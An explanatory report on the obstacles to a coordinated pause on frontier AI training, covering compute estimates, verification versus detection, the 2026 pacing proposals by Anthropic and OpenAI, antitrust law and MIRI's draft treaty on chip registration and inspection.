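# Why a coordinated pause on frontier AI training is hard

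## What a coordinated training pause is and why it is said to be hard

A coordinated pause on frontier AI training would be an agreement among several developers, or among the states that govern them, to stop training their most capable models under the same conditions. Developers have never carried one out. Campaigners and researchers called for such a pause in 2023, and the idea came back in 2026, when AI companies reported that their models were doing a growing share of the work of building the next ones. Much of the argument since then has been about whether rivals who distrust one another could agree to stop, and whether each could know that the others had stopped.

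In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each laboratory would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark give three reasons why this is harder for AI than for other technologies: training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", training uses general-purpose inputs, and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a laboratory that kept training during a pause might end up ahead.

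A training run is harder for outsiders to detect than a missile silo. A silo is a purpose-built shaft in a fixed place, and satellites can photograph its construction. A training run is a calculation, and the data center where it happens looks much the same from above whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

General-purpose inputs, such as chips, electricity and engineers, are needed for training but also have many permitted uses. A company with a hundred thousand AI chips may be training a model, serving an old one or renting the chips out, so owning them doesn't prove that it is training.

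Developers have an incentive to defect from a pause because one that keeps training while its rivals stop may come out with the best models in the world. That advantage depends on the others complying and lasts only until they notice and resume training, so a defector has reason to train in secret.

These reasons depend on each other. If everyone could see every large training run, the temptation to cheat would matter less, because the others would resume training at once and the cheater would gain little. Imperfect monitoring might be good enough if a secret run put its owner only a few weeks ahead.

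Favaro and Clark left open the possibility of a pause. As evidence that states can build verification for complex technologies, they cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. They worried about time, because such regimes and the trust behind them took decades to build. They added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thought even this too hopeful, observing that the word "China" appears nowhere in Anthropic's analysis, although no global pause could work without China's participation.

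### What a pause would stop

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts those numbers. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of text over a very large data set. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of chips, linked to work as one machine, repeat this process for weeks or months.

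Reinforcement learning generally comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference, the everyday use of a model, means running it with its parameters fixed to produce outputs. The two overlap, because a model in reinforcement learning produces its attempts by inference.

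An agreement to pause training needs to define "training". When companies limited training on their own in 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pretraining.

Compute, the amount of calculation, gives negotiators something to count. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate the compute for pretraining as

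C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. Of the six operations, two go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. Inference needs only the first two. An imaginary model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain.

How long that takes depends on the number of chips and their speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a hundred thousand H100s would finish training the imaginary model in a little over 17 days. Laboratories use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, counting a chip three times as fast as an H100 as three. The conversion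 is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data, both of which affect how well they train models.

A pause would apply only to the largest training runs. In *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 opinion article in Mint, members of a research group that considers a pause feasible conceded that a small model being trained on a single computer might never be detected. They wrote that a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond current frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra.

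Few organisations can do that. "Frontier" is a relative term; Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) explained that OpenAI, Meta and regulators used it to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from the rest. In the United States the frontier laboratories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI. Goldstein names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed as the Chinese laboratories that follow them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A pause would therefore need perhaps eight signatories under two governments. That is few by the standards of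 arms control, but the laboratories are close enough that a few months of secret training could change their ranking.

### Pausing, pacing and proof

Much of the public discussion in the autumn of 2026 was about something milder than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed "pacing". Companies would keep training but would take the time to align each model (make it behave as people intend) and safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a pacing agreement as a coordinated commitment to slow capability development until safety research catches up, and distinguishes it from a moratorium.

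Under a full halt, an inspector would look for sufficiently large training runs, because any such run would be a breach. Pacing permits large runs, so the inspector would instead have to judge whether a company is improving its models too fast or skipping its safety work, which is hard to do from outside the company. This is why Amodei calls his first step, giving evaluators "employee-like access" to each laboratory, the key to making pacing commitments verifiable.

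Favaro and Clark granted that one laboratory could pause immediately, but thought this would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause, because it would change who leads without starting the wider deliberation they consider missing. Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

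A coordinated pause is meant to remove that objection by binding competitors too, and Anthropic expects it would join one if the others verifiably stopped. But the law firm Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow development as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

Another difficulty is proving compliance, where detection is easily confused with verification. Detection means noticing a forbidden activity, while verification means establishing, to the other parties' satisfaction, that a party is keeping the agreement. A satellite operator who spots an undeclared data centre has detected something, though it may not be a breach. Finding no such data centre would not verify compliance, because the training could be happening somewhere else or inside a declared site.

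Anthropic supplied an example later in the year, when it announced in November that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day pretraining began. The blogger still believed that Anthropic had moved something, because the delay also appeared in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A rival deciding whether to switch off its own training run would want more evidence than that.

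Favaro and Clark describe "detectability", which they call "a lower standard than verifiability", as much more challenging for AI than for other technologies. If they are right, a pause would run into difficulty even before anyone tried to meet the harder standard of satisfying a suspicious counterpart. Verification could still fail even if they are wrong about detection.

### From the 2023 letter to recursive self-improvement

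In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to this. Three years later, Anthropic set the same two conditions for a pause, that all key actors take part and that their compliance be verifiable. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the letter's early signatures, which eventually numbered more than 30,000.

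No laboratory paused as the letter had asked. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that the companies were "still going full steam ahead", though he thought the letter had made it safer to voice fears about AI in public. After a year, Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, wrote of the companies in *The Pause Letter* (2024), "If anything they have sped up." He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. Reid Hoffman, then at the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the signatories had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

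Part of that gap concerned what should trigger a pause. A threshold of "everything above GPT-4" reflected the date of the proposal more than any finding about danger. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper on how frontier developers might stop together, tied the decision to tests for dangerous capabilities, and noted that the calls for a moratorium had not done so. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and agreement that laboratories *should* pause does not create an arrangement under which they would. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was making a larger request, a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that this call had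 more than 50,000 signatures.

Amodei argues that the 2023 proposal "made little sense back then" because laboratories would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of models that could.

By 2026, recursive self-improvement had become a prospect. In this process, AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, until no human is needed. Anthropic said in June that this point had not arrived and was not inevitable. But it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the length of tasks models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined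 Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Associated Press reported in November that METR estimated the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice that of a year earlier, and thought much of the gain came from AI's own help.

Using AI systems to do AI research revives the case for a pause, because safety research and lawmaking may not speed up as much as AI development. It also makes a pause harder to keep, because a developer that breaks the pause might gain a larger lead each month if AI systems do its research.

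In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa disputed the warning. He said the increase in AI-written code is evidence of a helpful tool rather than "a great leap", and called a slowdown "literally impossible". The magazine noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing days before its warning.

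The concern was nevertheless widespread inside the industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder stressed in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him whether he would still object to a pause that included every relevant party, the only kind the June passage was about.

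### Three views and three questions

Favaro and Clark argue that laboratories can slow down only if they do so together and have proof that each has slowed. The Mint article argues that states could enforce a pause with means already within reach, chiefly by controlling the few companies on which the supply of AI chips depends. Others oppose any pause, because authoritarian states might use it to get ahead or because it would delay the technology's benefits.

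They differ on whether a developer can hide a training run in a way that a state cannot hide a missile silo, and whether an inspector can tell forbidden training from ordinary computing on the same machines. They also differ on how much a developer gains by continuing while the others stop.

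## The view that laboratories can slow down only together and with proof

Most people who hold this view run or work for the laboratories that would have to slow down. They agree that more time would be useful. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively, but it objected to slowing down alone because that might let "the least cautious actors" catch up and leave everyone less safe.

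Some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose laboratory A is three months ahead of laboratory B and both improve at the same rate. If A stops training for a year, the best model in the world stays as it is for three months, until B draws level. After that the frontier moves on at its old speed, and A ends the year nine months behind. A lone pause therefore delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter:

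delay = min(pause, lead)

A leader that stops for a few weeks slows the field by a few weeks, so the objection applies mainly to pauses of many months or years. The example also leaves out copying. If B learns a lot from A's published models, A's pause slows B too.

Anthropic responded that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require systems that let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped or slowed, and that prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise, and it gives up nothing until somebody builds those systems. It did say that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would help build them.

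OpenAI reached a similar position after stopping some of its own work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Both companies gain commercially if their rivals slow down too, so their testimony isn't disinterested. But OpenAI's recent experience of pausing alone gives it some standing to say what would make it pause again.

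### What the employees asked for

The July statement by laboratory employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), rests on the same reasoning. Its signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Because the tools for slowing the whole frontier don't exist, they asked the US government to help build them.

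The signatories include some of the most senior people in the industry, among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic. None of the first twenty signatories works for SpaceX or a Chinese laboratory, though a joint pause would have to include both.

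The signatories' personal comments range widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and concluded that the developers must coordinate to slow it. Danny Sawyer of Google, as The Decoder reported, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

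John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A laboratory that would slow down only if it expected its rivals to do the same has reason to want such knowledge. Schulman also hoped that laboratories would begin designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. The signatories agree that the industry should have a way to slow down, but not on when to use it or who should control it.

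### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September Amodei turned the general wish into a plan with three steps. A company can take the first step alone, by admitting outside evaluators. The second, limiting the pace of progress, requires the other companies in democratic countries to take part. The third, a global agreement, requires authoritarian governments as well. He did not insist on this order.

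The evaluators would come from an independent organisation such as METR and work inside the company, with offices, access badges and laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. They would check that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether models behave as intended. Amodei wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models. He says they could check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

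For a pause, this access matters more than any test of a finished model. Someone who can see the company's job schedules and talk to its engineers has a fair chance of noticing that a large training run has begun. But the evaluator must also be able to tell others and be believed. A Chinese laboratory may not accept the word of an American non-profit about an American company, and evaluators inside willing companies cannot see what a developer that refuses to admit them is doing.

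Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators place supervisors inside some large banks. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the comparison leaves out what gives those supervisors their power, which is the government's ability to impose serious penalties on a bank. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the arrangement remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies publish firm commitments.

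The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, objects that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of METR's funders, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The same article puts Anthropic's contract with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, at $1 billion over five years. A fee of that size would give Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic, although companies also pay their financial auditors.

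The laboratories have made partial progress since September. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for others, Altman said OpenAI would follow, and by the end of November Amodei had reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, recommended similar steps. thezvi thinks the laboratories are doing something useful but have not given the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This problem would be worse in a pause, because the details that would best prove a laboratory had stopped training are often the ones it least wants its rivals to learn.

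### From democratic companies to a global agreement

Under the next part of the September plan, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In Holland & Knight's example of a possible limit, if a model can exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at more than a set success rate, its developer would need certain safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Amodei also suggested limiting the inputs to progress, namely training compute, the kind of training run, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

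He thought regulation would work best because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. But laws take time, so in the meantime he wanted companies to set voluntary standards and the embedded evaluators to check that the companies followed them.

Amodei set out four levels of agreement with China and other authoritarian governments, and the Los Angeles Times describes them in order of difficulty. Governments could most easily ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next, they could require tests of models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder. The hardest level would be "full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

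Amodei defended the speed limit by comparing it with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage and might gain a good deal of safety. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody outside a laboratory can measure a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite can count missiles. This is a sound objection to monitoring from a distance, and it explains why Amodei's plan begins with people inside the companies. It also means a speed limit between rivals would depend on inspectors whom both governments let in.

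The heads of competing companies answered within days. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He too stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but outlined no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

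Only Altman's reply included a commitment, and it concerned evaluators rather than training. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This broke no promise, because the support of its AI chief had not bound Google to any limit. The executives agreed on a direction, but they did not agree to stop under the same conditions.

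### The November proposals for a law

By 30 November Amodei was asking Congress to act. He proposed that a law for frontier companies, and not for smaller ones, should rest on five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in some detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
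- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk were unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A newly trained model that is much more capable than its predecessors could not help to develop further frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
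- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he proposed no values for the thresholds.

The waiting period, which Amodei compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Suppose that each model halves the time needed to build the next, and that the first step takes six months. The following steps would take three months, then six weeks, then three, and the entire series would fit into one year. In practice, chip shortages and the time needed for experiments would slow the process before then, but the example shows why people worry about it. With a 90-day wait, each step would take at least 90 days. However fast the models became, a chain in which each one helps to build the next could grow by only about four models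 a year, or six with a 60-day wait.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic already applies a shorter version of this delay to itself, barring any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. A 14-day delay still allows 26 successive models a year, so it gives people a little time to study each new model but hardly limits how fast models can help build their successors.

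The rule would not halt training, since developers could keep using older models to build the next one. Its effect would also depend on what counts as "much more capable", because a company could avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models. Enforcing it would again require an evaluator with access to see what each model was doing inside the company.

Amodei also backed three bills to tighten American export controls on AI chips and related technology, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. The bills fit his aim of slowing down without losing the lead to China. But he would be asking the Chinese government to cooperate on the pace of AI development while the United States tries to hold Chinese companies back.

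### A change from the June offer

Amodei said in November that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". His company, Anthropic, had taken a different position in June, when it wrote that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world, that such a pause was not necessarily impossible, and that it expected to join one under the right conditions.

The two statements may be compatible. Favaro and Clark wrote about a temporary pause that all the leading developers had joined and could verify, whereas Amodei may have meant a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. His first reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, supports this reading, which thezvi shares. That reason would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped too.

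His other reasons would count against a pause even if every laboratory agreed to it. He wrote that AI has great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. Someone persuaded by these reasons might still want the option of a pause for an emergency, but would not be eager to use it. A rival considering Anthropic's June offer has reason to ask which of these positions the company would bring to a negotiation.

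Amodei added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", and he attached no condition about other laboratories. Anthropic has therefore said both that stopping alone accomplishes little and that it would stop alone if its own judgement of the danger changed. These positions are consistent, because a company can be obliged to stop even when stopping does little to change the outcome. But nobody outside the company can observe such a change of belief, so rivals can't plan around it.

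### OpenAI's thresholds

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, which relies on law, Altman and Brockman published one that relies on agreed standards instead. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed the people who use it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's capabilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

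A threshold needs a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test passage, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Because perplexity changes fairly smoothly as models grow, it could show that a model is approaching a limit before the model develops a particular dangerous skill.

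The measure would be a poor basis for a treaty in its present form. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei still welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. The larger gap in the proposal is that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded it.

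### Triggers, end conditions and a judge

Anthropic said in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which is a useful test for all these plans. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already worked through those questions in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). The paper is now of historical interest but remains a good model of how the parts of a pause fit together.

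In their scheme, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume the paused work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause, which differ in what makes the laboratories comply. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. This needs no negotiation, but a developer that does not pause loses only its reputation. In another version, the developers agree in advance to pause together under stated conditions. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is close to this, and both have the weakness that the parties must judge one another.

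In another version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom have agreed to stop if any model fails. Companies then no longer evaluate their own models, but the auditor can test only the models it knows about, so it would miss a secret training run. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with this, although several evaluators under separate contracts would not be equivalent to a single auditor. In the strictest version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities. Amodei's legislative principles most closely resemble this version. Such a law would cover companies that would never volunteer, but only within the government's jurisdiction.

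Under every version, a developer has a reason to test gently if its own failure would stop its work, and to dispute the result if a rival's failure would. The trigger therefore has to be specific enough that developers could not easily talk an honest judge out of applying it.

Some people who want a trigger would use it to redirect research rather than halt it. Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed this in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, replying to the employees' statement. The government would first define a threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues remain unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Their plan would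 disrupt companies less than a pause, but inspectors would find it harder to check how a company had redirected its resources than whether it had stopped a large training run.

A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. The 2023 open letter asked for at least six months. A date is easy to verify, but six months may pass with the danger unchanged. A condition such as "until people can monitor the model" is tied to the danger, but the laboratories would disagree about whether they had met it, and those falling behind commercially would be the most eager to say they had. Altman and Brockman admit that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Amodei's waiting period combines a date with a condition, setting a fixed term that an agency may extend.

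So a pause needs an adjudicator, and the industry disagrees about who should set the limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set them for everyone. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but doesn't address aligning the officials who could switch it off. Those who want a stricter rule are also dissatisfied. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

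### Competition law

American antitrust law makes it risky for laboratories to settle these questions among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts hold some agreements, such as price fixing, illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

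An agreement among competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal *per se*. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that if a court classified a pause this way, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. The firm contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A judge would view the second promise much more favorably, but it isn't a coordinated pause.

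In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected that argument and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful in some industry should take the argument to Congress.

Existing safe harbours protect only part of what a pause would require. The main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, it also limits private claims against them to actual damages, instead of the triple damages American antitrust law normally allows. Laboratories could probably use it to share safety research. But a pause is meant to restrict the laboratories' research outside the venture, and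 the Act covers such restrictions only where they are needed to protect shared secrets.

Amodei replies that the government can remove the obstacle by mediating between the companies or waiving antitrust restrictions. Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before it acts on safety. He is clearly right about some measures, since a company can let evaluators in or delay its own model without making an agreement with a competitor. His claim becomes doubtful when a company makes its restraint depend on a rival's promise to do the same, as a coordinated pause requires.

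Gomez opposes a waiver because he thinks commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for so consequential a technology. A law ordering every frontier developer to stop under the same conditions would meet much of his objection. It would also address the antitrust problem, since a government restraint is not an agreement among competitors. Companies can legally lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government. But Congress or an agency would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions are met, and an American law would not bind laboratories in China.

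## The view that a pause could be checked with means already available

The laboratory employees asked for tools to slow AI development because they think those tools don't exist yet. Other researchers reply that governments could start with the tools they have. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of companies make. On-site inspection also has a precedent, since American and Russian inspectors have counted warheads inside each other's military bases. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is computing, its owner can switch it off while they watch. On this view, a pause would depend mainly on a decision by the American and Chinese governments, and better technology would make it cheaper and less intrusive.

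The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with a commentary on each article. They want the treaty to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They believe it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will is missing.

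The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. The two would form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits as AI develops.

### What the treaty would forbid

Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission in advance, and smaller ones would not. Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a developer could train a model with 50 billion parameters on about 3.3 trillion tokens before reaching the ban. A model with one billion parameters would need permission beyond about 1.7 trillion tokens.

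Many existing models were trained with more compute than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 such models by mid-2025. People could keep using them, but developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to any model that predates the treaty. For example, OpenAI could keep serving Astra, but it could not train a larger successor or give Astra another large round of reinforcement learning.

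To train a model between the two thresholds, a developer would have to show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. It would then need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a start-up in Texas training a modest language model would need a Chinese official's consent. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

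Scher and colleagues set the thresholds this low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Better algorithms also make it possible to train a more capable model with the same amount of compute, so the treaty would ban research that makes training much more efficient.

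States would also have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. The reason for this number is the time a hidden cluster would need to break the rules:

time = FLOP threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use low-precision arithmetic and get half the chips' theoretical speed, or about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second from each H100. That gives these times:

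| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Someone with 16 unregistered chips could do enough training in a week to require permission, but would need two years to reach the banned amount. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. The largest data centres could break the ban in an afternoon, so the proposal calls for monitors there from the first day.

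### Registration, inspection and the response to violations

Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, declare their locations and serial numbers, and bring them under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller clusters would move into bigger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To find undeclared chips, governments would compare sales records, satellite images and electricity use, question technicians, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

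The 120 days look optimistic, since the authors themselves say in an appendix that they expect governments to need up to two years to track down all the clusters of between 16 and 100 chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) said that large data centres should be easy to find but he was unsure about small ones.

At each declared site, the coalition could combine resident inspectors with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. It could also ask the operator to declare what the chips had computed, then rerun some of that work elsewhere to see whether the results match. Scher described research on such checks as early-stage. The treaty allows for this by requiring the owner to power down any chips that the technical body cannot check well enough. A state could therefore join before better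 methods are ready, but it might have to give up some permitted uses of its chips until then.

A state that suspects a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection". Once the Executive Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and each state would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. For violations, the council could demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop someone from building superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The authors found no clear precedent for the second requirement.

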